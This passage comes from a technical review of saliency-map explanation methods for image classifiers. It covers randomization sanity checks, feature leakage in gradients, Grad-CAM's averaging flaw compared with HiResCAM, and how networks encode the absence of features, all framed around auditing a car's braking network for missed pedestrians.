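Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the original tests used images with one main object in the middle. If an image contains only a handwritten digit, the correct map for a trained network highlights the digit. A random network may also respond mostly to the digit, because the image contains nothing else. The two maps would then look alike even if the saliency method worked perfectly.

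Yona and Greenfeld therefore changed the task. In one experiment, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves. On a whole digit, this network's Guided Backpropagation map clearly differed from a random network's. In another, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. They fine-tuned a network to about 77% accuracy on these pairs. Its maps marked the espresso, while a random network's maps marked both pictures. Guided Backpropagation did as well as the input gradient, so they see no reason in these tests to prefer one to the other.

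Their evidence is a set of example maps, and it doesn't undo the earlier failures on ordinary photographs. But the paired pictures are closer to the engineer's problem than random weights are. A random network doesn't ignore the pedestrian, because its output usually changes a little with every part of the image. The network trained on pairs didn't need the baboon to predict the label, and the map usefully left the baboon dark. An engineer could run the same test on street scenes by pasting in pedestrians who have no bearing on the label, training a network on those scenes, and checking whether the map still outlines the pedestrians.

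### Noise and unchanged layers

Binder and colleagues raise a different problem, which is that random noise scores very well on this test. A program that doesn't use the network at all and draws new random dots each time would produce unrelated maps before and after randomization. Their structural similarity would be close to zero, which is the best possible score. Input gradients in deep ReLU networks look a lot like noise, which may partly explain why they do well.

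Partway through top-down randomization, the network is $g(\phi(x))$, where $\phi$ is the lower layers, still trained, and $g$ is the upper layers, now random. If $\phi$ doesn't respond to the pedestrian, no choice of $g$ can make the output respond. A map that correctly shows this omission would leave the pedestrian dark both before and after randomization, and the test would penalize the method because the map didn't change.

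Binder and colleagues kept the layers of VGG-16, an image classifier, up to layer 12 and randomized the rest. In their maps, a lake surface and an area of grass were irrelevant both before and after. Strong signals also tend to survive randomization. Their theorem implies that if one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another with the same number of activations, the weaker group makes the larger positive contribution to a unit with random weights at most about 3% of the time. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unaltered, randomizing that layer may barely change the output, in which case the map shouldn't change much either.

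They also found that Guided Backpropagation did better than the input gradient and Integrated Gradients in a test that blurs the highest-scoring patches and measures how far the output falls. Such tests are unreliable, as the AttributionLab rankings showed, so this result doesn't vindicate Guided Backpropagation, but it does make the ranking from the randomization test look less certain. Binder and colleagues recommend using the randomization test only to check whether randomization changes the map, not to rank the methods that pass.

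*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) presents two revised tests. One averages the maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing them, which removes much of the noise from the maps. The other randomizes the whole network and measures how much more disordered the scores become. Guided Backpropagation ranked above the input gradient on the second test. Every method showed some change, so all of them passed by the yes-or-no standard, including Guided Backpropagation, which had shown no change in 2018. Whether it passes evidently depends on how much change the tester requires.

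The revisions are only a modest improvement. Hedström and colleagues rated each test's reliability from 0 to 1, and no version scored above 0.74 in any setting. A map of pure noise, which should rank last, sometimes ranked above Grad-CAM.

### Object detectors

A car's software usually needs to locate people as well as classify images. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) applied the tests to three detectors, using Guided Backpropagation, Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of each. They made separate maps for an object's class ("person") and for the position of each side of its bounding box. For the weight test, they scored the maps by eye on six criteria, such as whether the random network's map looked like an edge detector's output or differed in texture from the original map.

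The choice of detector mattered more than the choice of method. All four methods scored 7, the maximum, on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD, an older detector, where the maps resembled edge detection. On Faster R-CNN, Integrated Gradients scored 5 but Guided Backpropagation scored only 1, because a checkerboard pattern covered its maps when the weights were random. Guided Backpropagation differs from the plain gradient only at ReLU units, and EfficientDet-D0 has none, so the method's good score there is weak evidence of how it would do on another detector.

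This is thin evidence, since the weight test used only 15 images and a subjective scoring scheme. The paper's conclusions are also not fully consistent. It states that every method passes the weight test, but also that only EfficientDet-D0 gives maps that pass both tests, although it describes the label test only for SSD. In that test, the maps for some objects differed mainly in texture and intensity. The largest scores in the printed examples differ between the two networks by about thirteen orders of magnitude, a difference that scaling each map to its own maximum would hide.

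### Transformers

Most of these results come from convolutional networks, but many current vision models are transformers, which cut the image into patches and use attention to mix information between them. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 saliency methods on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks don't reliably carry over. *HiLRP* (2026) reports that none of the earlier methods it tested was reliable on every family of vision transformer. Both results are reasons not to assume that a method that passes a randomization test on Inception v3 would also pass on a transformer, although neither result comes from such a test.

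Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, ran the weight test on their own transformer-like network. They restricted the mixing between patches so that the class score is a sum of one contribution per patch, and the saliency map shows these contributions. The restriction lowers accuracy: the larger version gets 75.0% on ImageNet, against 83.6% for a comparable standard transformer. When they randomized the final classification layer, the correlation between the new map and the original fell below 0.5, and it stayed low as they randomized more layers.

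The low similarity can't establish that the marked regions are the regions the model uses, though Jeanneret and colleagues take it as a sign that they are. Their better argument is that the network's design ties the map to the score. But a patch that contributes zero may still matter, because the attention step divides a fixed total weight among the patches, so removing one changes the weights of the others.

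### What a pass or a fail establishes

If a completely random network produces the same outline of the pedestrian as the trained one, the outline is no evidence that the trained network uses the pedestrian, so the engineer can't use that method on that network to rule out an omission. This is true even if Yona and Greenfeld are right that the task, not the method, causes the match.

The comparison should use only the scores of the object's pixels, with their signs and on a common scale. A pedestrian may take up less than a tenth of the image, so changes in the background could give the whole map a low similarity score even if the person's outline stayed exactly the same.

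If a method has no randomness of its own, passing these tests shows that its map depends on the weights in some way, but not that it marks the right places. For example, an input-gradient map flipped left to right changes whenever the original does, so it passes both tests equally well, but it shows a pedestrian on the left of the road as being on the right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore treats the two tests as necessary but not sufficient. Grad-CAM passed both, yet it can highlight parts of an image that the network cannot use.

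## Methods that pass the checks and still mark unused regions

Like Grad-CAM, the input gradient passed the randomization tests but can still highlight a part of an image that the network doesn't need. For someone looking for omissions, this error is worse than wrongly leaving a region dark. An engineer will probably investigate a pedestrian that the saliency map leaves dark, but a highlighted pedestrian looks like proof that the network responded.

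### A block with no information in it

Gradient maps rest on the assumption that pixels with larger gradients matter more to the prediction. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this assumption with BlockMNIST, a dataset they built from a standard collection of handwritten digits. Each image has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a 0 or a 1, and this digit is the label. The other, the null block, contains a square pattern of lines unrelated to the label. The digit is on top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

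Shah and colleagues trained a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler network in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. Both reached 99.99% accuracy on new images, which they could do only by using the digit. Setting every pixel of the null block to zero changed almost none of the predictions. Yet the gradient maps marked both the digit and the null block. The same thing happened with the digits 2 and 4, with 3 and 7, and with all ten digits.

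The zeroing check compares predicted labels, not scores, so the null block could still shift the score a little. It probably does, because occlusion, which measures such shifts, marked the null block too. The experiment therefore shows that the network can make the same decisions without the null block, but not that its output is independent of it. In the braking scene, a billboard could similarly shift the score without ever changing whether the car brakes.

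### Feature leakage

In a control experiment, Shah and colleagues trained the same kinds of network on images that always had the digit on top. The null block looked the same as before, but the gradient maps no longer highlighted it. The only change was that no training image had a digit at the bottom.

In feature leakage, the gradient for one image marks places that carry the signal in other images. These marks are unlikely to be left over from the random weights the networks started with, because the gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before it and uncorrelated with them.

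The networks trained with the digit on top were only about 55% accurate when it was at the bottom, barely better than guessing. They had learned to detect a digit in a particular place, even though a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere.

The gradient is calculated correctly in these cases. If someone drew faint strokes of a digit in the null block, the score would change, and the gradient gives the rate of that change. Shah and colleagues agree that this is natural in hindsight. They object because people use the maps to find out which parts of the image in front of them mattered, and someone who sees a bright null block will conclude that the square pattern mattered.

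Leakage could hide an omission. Suppose a braking network recognises people on foot but not people in wheelchairs, and people on foot often wait at the kerb in its training footage. When a wheelchair user is at the kerb, the gradient there may be large because making the pixels look slightly more like a standing person would raise the score. The map would then mark the wheelchair user, even though they have no effect on the braking decision.

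A much smaller version of the task makes the mechanism easy to follow. Each example consists of ten numbers. One of the first five, chosen at random, is +1 or −1, and its sign is the label. The other nine numbers are zero. This score classifies every example correctly:

$$S = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5$$

The model's gradient is 1 for each of the first five numbers and 0 for the last five in every example. A gradient map would correctly leave the last five unmarked, since they never carry the signal. But it would mark all of the first five, although four of them are empty in any one example.

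A linear score like this one can't do better, because its gradient is the same for every input. A neural network could, but Shah and colleagues found that ordinary training doesn't make it do so. They trained MLPs with one hidden layer of 10,000 units on this task, and the gradients were again equal across the first five positions. Their Theorem 1 proves a general version for any even number of positions, with a little noise added. It concerns classifiers that separate the two labels by the widest possible margin, which training reaches if it converges. At least one such classifier always has a gradient that is equally large at every position that can carry the signal and zero at the rest. The proof assumes a single, infinitely wide hidden layer, so it doesn't cover a ResNet or a network trained on street scenes.

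Multiplying the gradient by the input would fix the ten-number example, because the four misleading positions contain zeros, but it doesn't fix BlockMNIST, where the null block contains lines. Shah and colleagues tried Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation, occlusion and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. All of them marked the null block when the digit's position varied, and did not mark it when the digit was always on top.

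### Retraining on the marked pixels

To test gradients on ordinary photographs, Shah and colleagues devised a measure called DiffROAR, which is based on an earlier test called ROAR (remove and retrain). They rank the pixels of every image by the size of their gradients and make two new datasets. One keeps only the top $k$ percent of pixels in each image and the other keeps only the bottom $k$ percent, with everything else set to zero. They then train a new network of the same type on each dataset and subtract the accuracies:

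$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy on top } k\% - \text{accuracy on bottom } k\%$$

A random ranking would average zero. If large gradients mark the informative pixels, the result should be positive.

The score was positive for MLPs trained on photographs of house numbers and close to zero for MLPs trained on small pictures of clothing. It was negative for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, whenever the datasets kept less than about 40% of the pixels. The same was true of a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-10, which sorts 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad groups. A negative score means that a new network learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest.

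The negative result doesn't hold for every model. When Shah and colleagues kept 20% of the pixels, DenseNet-121 scored about −5 percentage points, but Inception v3 and VGG-11 scored about +2 and +1. The two positive scores are poor for a method that is supposed to find the important pixels, but they aren't a reversal.

Retraining also has problems as a test. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) points out that the retrained network is not the one being examined, so a finding about one may not hold for the other. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of the blacked-out area can reveal the class. If that area follows the outline of a bird, the retrained network can learn to recognise the bird from the outline alone.

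Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found that blurring a saliency map improved its average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring can't add information about the network. ROAR removes the top-ranked pixels and treats a larger loss of accuracy as better, which favours masks that remove solid areas. On photographs of birds, a retrained network had 62% accuracy after 90% of the pixels were removed at random, but 5% after the same total area was removed as a single rectangle.

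Song and colleagues didn't test DiffROAR, but the same bias could affect it. If the top-ranked pixels clump on the object while the bottom-ranked ones are scattered over the whole picture, the scattered pixels might give a new network more information about the scene. DiffROAR would then be negative even though the map had marked the right object. When Shah and colleagues repeated the measurement without retraining, the ResNets gave the same pattern, but the standard MLPs now did well. However, the test images in that version no longer resembled anything the networks had trained on.

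DiffROAR has a more basic flaw when used to audit omissions. If a braking network ignores pedestrians, a correct map ranks their pixels last. But a new network trained on those bottom-ranked pixels would learn to brake for pedestrians, so DiffROAR would be low or negative even though the map was right about the original network. Shah and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the retrained networks learn the same features as the original, but that assumption fails when the original has an omission. BlockMNIST is better evidence against the gradient because the right answer is known there.

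### What adversarial training fixes and what it costs

Shah and colleagues found much better gradients in networks that had gone through adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify images correctly despite small changes chosen to mislead it as much as possible. On BlockMNIST, the gradients and the other five methods all marked the digit and left the null block dark for these networks. DiffROAR was positive on all four image datasets and rose with the size of the changes used in training. For the DenseNet, Inception and VGG networks, it was about 15 points with 20% of the pixels kept.

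The ten-number example suggests why. Shah and colleagues trained a network to withstand changes of up to 0.35 in every number. The plain sum can't do that. If the true signal is $x_1 = 1$, an attacker can lower each of the first five numbers by 0.35, which takes the score from 1 to $1 - 5(0.35) = -0.75$ and reverses the label. A score that disregards small values can withstand the attack:

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \big[\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i - 0.5)\big]$$

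After the attack, $x_1$ is 0.65 and contributes 0.15, while the others are at −0.35 and contribute nothing, so the label is still correct. On the original example, the gradient is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for the four empty positions. The gradient of the network that Shah and colleagues trained was also concentrated on the number that carried the signal.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer a more general explanation. Training for robustness penalises sensitivity in every direction, but a network needs some sensitivity to the features that determine the label to classify correctly, so it loses sensitivity to everything else first. They tested this on images of digits with a letter "A" added as a distraction. A standard ResNet-18 already reacted less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the gap was much larger for the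 robust version. They don't rigorously prove that robust training must work this way.

The remedy requires a different network. If the car's braking network had ordinary training, a clean map from an adversarially trained copy describes only the copy, which may well respond to different things. An engineer could put the robust network in the car instead, but in Shah and colleagues' experiments the robust networks were less accurate on unaltered images. Srinivas and colleagues found that when adversarial training was strengthened beyond a certain point, the networks lost sensitivity to real differences between images, and then both their accuracy and the quality of their gradients fell. A braking network trained that strongly could have a clean map and still fail to respond to a faint figure on a dark road, an omission created by the training.

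### A region with no path to the output

Grad-CAM can mark a region that, unlike the null block in BlockMNIST, isn't connected to the output. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) showed this in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* by cutting some of the connections in a network based on VGG-16.

The convolutional layers of their network output 256 grids of 14 by 14 cells, which feed a dense layer with separate weights for each cell. They kept the weights for the bottom nine rows of each grid at zero throughout training, so the dense layer used only the top five rows. Each cell depends on a large patch of the image, so these five rows are still affected by pixels well below the middle of the picture. Only the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, can't affect the output. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 71.5%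 for the same design without the zeroed weights.

They made 100 test images by joining parts of two photographs of the same kind of animal, with one part in the unseen area. They made another 100 with an image generator that drew one animal on top of another. The network's treatment of the lower animal is close to the omission an auditor worries about, because the convolutional layers process the animal as usual but later layers don't use its features. A braking network could likewise detect a pedestrian in its early layers and discard the detection later.

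Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured how much of each map lay in the unseen area:

$$\mu = \frac{\lVert L_{\text{unseen}} \rVert_2}{\lVert L \rVert_2}$$

The score is the square root of the summed squares of the map's values in the unseen area, divided by the same quantity for the whole map. A correct map would score zero, and a completely even map would score 49 on the scale below.

| Method | Joined photographs ($\mu \times 100$) | Generated images ($\mu \times 100$) |
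|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| EigenCAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |

A Grad-CAM map that scores 22.7 has about 5% of its squared strength in the unseen area, so the score isn't a percentage of the map's brightness. Grad-CAM's score varied a lot between images, with a standard deviation of about 13 on the joined photographs. EigenCAM, which finds the dominant pattern in the grids without using the class score, did no better than an even map. A shorter 2025 version of the paper, *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, gives the same results.

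### One weight for the whole grid

The error occurs because Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each grid. Suppose a grid has two cells, with an activation of 2 in the upper cell and 3 in the lower, and the score uses only the upper cell, so the gradients are 1 and 0. Grad-CAM averages these to get a weight of 0.5 and multiplies both activations by it. The upper cell gets a value of 1 and the lower cell gets 1.5, so the cell that the score doesn't use appears brighter.

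Averaging can also darken a region that the network uses. If the gradients were 1 and −3, the weight would be −1 and both cells would be negative. Grad-CAM sets negative cells to zero, so the upper cell would be dark even though it raises the score.

All the methods in the table except HiResCAM use one weight per grid, though they calculate it differently. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, in a simple network with random weights and more than 20 filters, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive in an unseen area wherever the image isn't blank. The average is positive because the weighted sum in that setting is as likely to be negative as positive, and Grad-CAM sets the negative values to zero. The experiment with the trained network is therefore stronger evidence.

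The experiment used one network with an artificial cut and 200 test images, so it doesn't establish how often Grad-CAM misleads people in practice. This error can't happen in many common networks. ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet average each grid before the final layer, so every cell in a grid has the same gradient and Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging the gradients. The error can happen only in a network that treats the same feature differently in different places. It makes sense for a braking network to do that, because a person in the lane matters more than one on the pavement.

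In *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) found the same fault with a different test. They arranged four photographs in a square, passed each one through the convolutional layers separately and gave each its own classifier, so the score for the top left photograph couldn't depend on the other three. They put another photograph of the same class in the bottom right corner, and Grad-CAM marked both. It did so with VGG-19 and also with ResNet-152, because the separate classifiers had removed the averaging that normally prevents this fault in a ResNet.

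The plain gradient did almost perfectly on this test, because the gradient across a missing connection is exactly zero. Guided Backpropagation did too, although it had failed the original randomization tests. Occlusion also did well, because covering a disconnected photograph can't change the score. Grad-CAM passed the randomization tests but did poorly on this one, so passing one kind of test doesn't guarantee passing the other. Even a method that passes both can mark something the network's decision doesn't need, as the gradient did with the null block in BlockMNIST.

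### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, had already identified the averaging step as a problem and proposed leaving it out. HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient and adds up the grids:

$$L_{uv} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S}{\partial A^k_{uv}}\, A^k_{uv}$$

In the two-cell example, it correctly gives 2 and 0. The method is gradient times input, applied to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels.

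Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM marks only locations that raise the class score, provided the network has a single dense layer after the convolutions. The class score is then a weighted sum of the cells plus a constant, and the map shows the terms of that sum. They give no guarantee for other designs, such as the network that Taimeskhanov and colleagues cut, which has three dense layers. HiResCAM scored zero there because the cut made the gradients zero. Like gradient times input, HiResCAM with several dense layers can also miss a feature when the score has levelled off.

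HiResCAM also left too much of the image blank. In the cut network, its maps were blank over the bottom 61%, although only the bottom 24% had no effect on the output. Pixels in the band between, 37% of the image, could influence the score through cells in the top five rows, but the map shows each cell's contribution at the cell's own position. If a pedestrian's legs were in that band, an engineer could wrongly conclude that the network ignores them. The proof doesn't rule out this error because it covers cells in the last convolutional layer, not pixels.

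People may prefer the less accurate map. Draelos and Carin showed online workers pairs of maps for 250 combinations of image and class, and asked which one focused more on the named object. For "person", 65% of the answers favoured Grad-CAM and 22% favoured HiResCAM. Grad-CAM tends to highlight more of the object than the network used, which makes the map look more sensible. If a network responded only to a pedestrian's shoes, a map that highlighted the whole body would falsely reassure the engineer.

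### Vision transformers

Neither Shah and colleagues nor Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested a vision transformer, but Grad-CAM's averaging step is also used with these networks. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (2025), for example, averages each channel's gradient over all the patches of the X-ray and applies that average to every patch. This may produce the same error, depending on whether the rest of the network treats the patches alike.

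A transformer also has more than one place to take the map from. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026), an audit of published uses, found that some papers call the input to Grad-CAM only a "feature map" or "attention map", without identifying which part of the network it came from. This choice can determine whether the map is blank. Many of these transformers classify an image from a single extra token, which collects information from the patches through attention. After the last attention step, the patches can no longer affect the score, so their gradients are all zero and a map taken there is blank. A pedestrian would be dark on it even if the network responded strongly to them. A map from just before that step can have nonzero values.

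*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, lists HiResCAM among current methods, along with several that combine attention weights with gradients to produce class-specific maps. Draelos and Carin's guarantee doesn't extend to transformers, so using HiResCAM on one is reasonable but unproven.

An engineer who isn't sure about a method can repeat the cutting experiment on a copy of the braking network. If the map comes from a layer that feeds directly into a dense layer, the engineer sets the dense layer's weights for the pedestrian's cells to zero and draws the map again. The copy doesn't need retraining, because the engineer is testing only the map. Any brightness left on those cells is an error, since the copy's score can't depend on them. This check would expose Grad-CAM's averaging but not feature leakage, because cutting the connections sets the gradient at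 those cells to zero whether or not it was misleading before.

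## When the model relies on something being absent

If the braking network has learned to brake for people only at zebra crossings, it won't brake for a pedestrian elsewhere, and no saliency map can mark the missing stripes as the reason. Hesse and colleagues studied this kind of dependence in image classifiers and adapted two existing explanation methods to reveal it.

### How a network encodes an absence

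Their definition compares a unit's activation on the same image with and without some concept, such as a dog's snout. Let $C$ be 1 if the concept is present in image $x$ and 0 if it isn't. A unit $z$ encodes the absence of the concept if

$$z(x, C=1) < z(x, C=0)$$

Adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation when the rest of the image stays the same. The unit can be anywhere in the network, including the output.

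A unit in a network can become active when a concept is absent if it has a negative connection from a unit that detects the concept, plus some source of positive input. Without the positive input, it would be inactive whether or not the concept was present. That input can come from another concept, an average over the previous layer or a constant. Fruit flies have a motion detector that works in a similar way. Rightward motion activates it and leftward motion inhibits it, which helps the fly distinguish something moving to the right from an approaching predator, whose outline expands in several directions at once.

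### The green pixel

Hesse and colleagues trained a tiny network on mostly black images that contained 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels. Half the images also had one green pixel, and the network had to identify which ones did. One internal unit came to respond to red and blue, and another to green. The red-and-blue unit had a positive connection to the score for "no green pixel", and the green unit had a negative connection to it.

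A simplified version with made-up weights shows what happens to the map. Let $r$ be the total brightness of the red pixels and $g$ the total brightness of the green ones:

$$S_{\text{no green}} = 0.1\,r - 2g$$

An image with ten red pixels at full brightness and no green pixel scores 1. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives 0.1 to each red pixel and zero to everything else. These scores correctly account for the difference in output between this image and a black one, but a reader would conclude that the network recognises this class by its red pixels, which are just as common in the other class. The map can't highlight a green pixel because images in this class never contain one.

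The plain gradient is a partial exception. It is −2 for the green channel of every pixel, because adding green anywhere would lower the score. But the value is the same everywhere, so the map would be evenly tinted and wouldn't highlight any region.

Non-target attribution computes the map for the same "no green pixel" score, but on an image that does contain a green pixel. In the simplified version, the ten red pixels still get 0.1 each, while the green pixel gets −2. This large negative value means the green pixel counts against the class, so the class relies on its absence. Hesse and colleagues found the same pattern in the trained network.

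Non-target attribution needs a signed map. Grad-CAM would set the green pixel's attribution to zero, and a map of absolute values would make the pixel look like evidence for the class. The method might also have explained why the classifier mistook Google PAIR's cats for dogs when they had no watermark, because a map of the "dog" score on a cat picture with a watermark should be negative over the watermark.

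The other adaptation changes feature visualization, which normally looks for inputs that make a unit as active as possible. Hesse and colleagues look for the input that makes it least active:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x z(x)$$

The method uses the unit's value before the ReLU step, because ReLU would turn every negative value into zero and make a suppressed unit look the same as one with no input. The patch with the lowest "no green pixel" score contains a green pixel.

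The trained network had also learned to encode the absence of red pixels in its "green pixel" score, although red pixels don't help to tell the classes apart.

### Pasting patches into photographs

Hesse and colleagues looked for encoded absences in three larger networks, all classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each unit in the last layer before the classification step, they found the 100 photographs that activated it most. They then pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each photograph and measured the unit's activation again. They found the least-activating patches by sliding a window across ImageNet photographs and keeping the eight with the lowest activation.

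| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least-activating patch | Most-activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

Any pasted patch covers part of the photograph and adds unnatural edges, so random patches serve as a comparison. In VGG19, a random patch lowered the average activation by 0.30 and a least-activating patch lowered it by 2.04, so most of the drop came from what the patch showed. With patches of 64 by 64 pixels, the average activation was 2.41 for random patches and −0.38 for least-activating ones. The effect was much smaller in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The token it uses for classification hardly changed when patches were pasted in, so the measure for this network was the lowest activation among all the tokens.

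The least-activating patches had a statistically significant effect, compared with random ones, on all 512 units in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in ViT-B/16. Hesse and colleagues conclude that most units encode absences. This is partly to be expected, because they chose the patches for their low activation, and the definition counts any decrease, however small. The results don't show how much the networks' decisions depend on absences.

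In another experiment, Hesse and colleagues took each photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, found the most important unit, and pasted eight of the patches that activated that unit least along the photograph's borders. This changed the predicted class 84% of the time, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch that suppresses one dog breed may also be evidence for another. When the researchers prevented the patches from increasing any unit's activation, the prediction changed 8.2% of the time, compared with 3.5% for random patches. So absences do affect some decisions, but they account for only a small part of the 84%. The true effect may be larger, since the patches targeted only one unit per photograph.

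The units often seemed to rule out similar classes. For instance, features of Leonbergers, another breed of dog, suppressed a unit that was important for recognising Border Collies. The published examples look tidier than the units are, because the researchers picked three patches by hand from each set of eight, and the full sets show a mixture of concepts. Still, a driving network might separate similar road users in the same way. If a pedestrian unit relied on the absence of wheels, it could fail to respond to a person pushing a bicycle.

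### A skin classifier that relied on a missing patch

Skin-cancer images provide a real example of a network learning to rely on an absence. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) trained a standard classifier on a collection in which 46% of the benign images, and none of the malignant ones, contained a coloured patch, which is a chart for calibrating colour. When the researchers pasted coloured patches next to malignant lesions, the share of these lesions that the classifier recognised fell from 88.6% to 19.1%. They also replaced the patches in benign images with synthetic skin, which changed the diagnosis to malignant for about a fifth of these images and reduced the share correctly called benign from 99.9% to 78.8%.

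Hesse and colleagues made the bias stronger by adding an artificial coloured patch to every benign training image and to none of the malignant ones. Their network has separate scores for benign and malignant and chooses the higher one. A common way to correct such a bias is to penalise the network during training whenever the map for an image's true class marks the patch. Because only benign images had patches, this affected only the benign score. Hesse and colleagues added a penalty on the map of the malignant score for the same benign images, which is a non-target attribution:

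$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} + \lambda\,(A_{\text{benign}} + A_{\text{malignant}})$$

Here $A_{\text{benign}}$ and $A_{\text{malignant}}$ are the average sizes of the attributions inside the coloured patch for the two scores, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The usual correction uses $2A_{\text{benign}}$ in place of the sum, so that the total weight is the same.

| Training | Accuracy, no patches in test images | Malignant lesions recognised, with patch added | Accuracy, patches only on malignant images |
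|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51% | 0% | 2% |
| Penalty on benign score only | 77% | 17% | 41% |
| Penalty on both scores | 81% | 43% | 59% |

With the usual correction, the network recognised 88% of malignant lesions in images without patches, but only 17% when the lesion had a patch next to it. The training had made the benign score less dependent on the patch, but the patch still lowered the malignant score. An ordinary map of the malignant score on a malignant training image couldn't have revealed this, because those images had no patches.

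Penalising both scores made the network as accurate on images without patches as one trained without the bias, and Hesse and colleagues take this as a sign that they had removed the bias. But adding a patch still cut the share of malignant lesions recognised from 88% to 43%. Some of that drop may have a cause other than the bias. Nauta and colleagues retrained their classifier on images in which synthetic skin had replaced every patch, and pasting in patches still reduced the share it recognised from 83.9% to 51.2%. They suspect that the classifier reacts unreliably to patches because it has never seen any.

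Penalising both scores also worked best when only half of the training images had the bias. With patches only on malignant images, it reached 64% accuracy, compared with 46% for the usual correction. For a vision transformer trained on the fully biased images, the gain was smaller, from 56% to 60%. In every case, however, the researchers had to know about the coloured patch in advance and mark its position in each training image. They also set the strength of the penalty using images without the bias, which someone with a real biased collection might not have.

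### Pertinent negatives

A related method looks for what must stay absent from a particular input for the model to keep its answer. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) takes the idea from medicine. A patient with a cough, a cold and a fever could have flu or pneumonia, but without sputum or chills the diagnosis is probably flu. Sputum and chills are "pertinent negatives". For a network that reads handwritten digits, the pertinent negative of a 3 might be a short horizontal line at the top, which would turn it into a 5.

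The method searches for the smallest addition $\delta$ to the image $x$ that changes the label:

$$\min_{\delta \ge 0}\; c\,\max\{S_{\text{old}} - S_{\text{new}},\, -\kappa\} + \beta\lVert\delta\rVert_1 + \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + \gamma\lVert x+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

$S_{\text{old}}$ is the score of the original label on the altered image, and $S_{\text{new}}$ is the highest score of any other label. The first term favours changing the label, up to a margin of $\kappa$. The next two keep the addition small and limit it to a few pixels. In the last term, AE is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce ordinary digits. It reproduces strange images badly, so this term favours realistic ones. Because $\delta$ can't be negative, the search can make pixels brighter but not darker.

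Dhurandhar and colleagues also tried the method on a network that rates invoices for the risk of fraud. Experts reviewed 45 invoices and accepted about 95% of the pertinent negatives. For example, one invoice was rated low-risk partly because the vendor was not from a high-risk country. The additions changed the label every time in these experiments, but this isn't separate evidence that the method works, because the search accepts only additions that change it.

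*Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative is equivalent to finding a counterfactual explanation, a change to the input that would change the output. The pertinent negative found depends on which other label is closest. Dhurandhar and colleagues think the method is most useful when the classes are similar, because a microwave differs from an aeroplane in so many ways that a list of what is missing would overwhelm the reader.

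### What "absent" means in a photograph

It is clear whether a warning sign is absent from an invoice. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, a black pixel can stand for absence. But Hesse and colleagues object that black pixels in natural photographs can carry meaning, for example when they show a pedestrian's dark coat. For colour images, Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest treating the most common pixel value as "no signal".

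Several of the same researchers later explained that simple rules about pixels fail because the background can be any colour (Luss, Chen and colleagues, 2019, *Generating Contrastive Explanations with Monotonic Attribute Functions*). Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat is standing in front of a white wall. Brightening the coat's pixels counts as an addition under the rule for digits, but the coat disappears if they become as bright as the wall.

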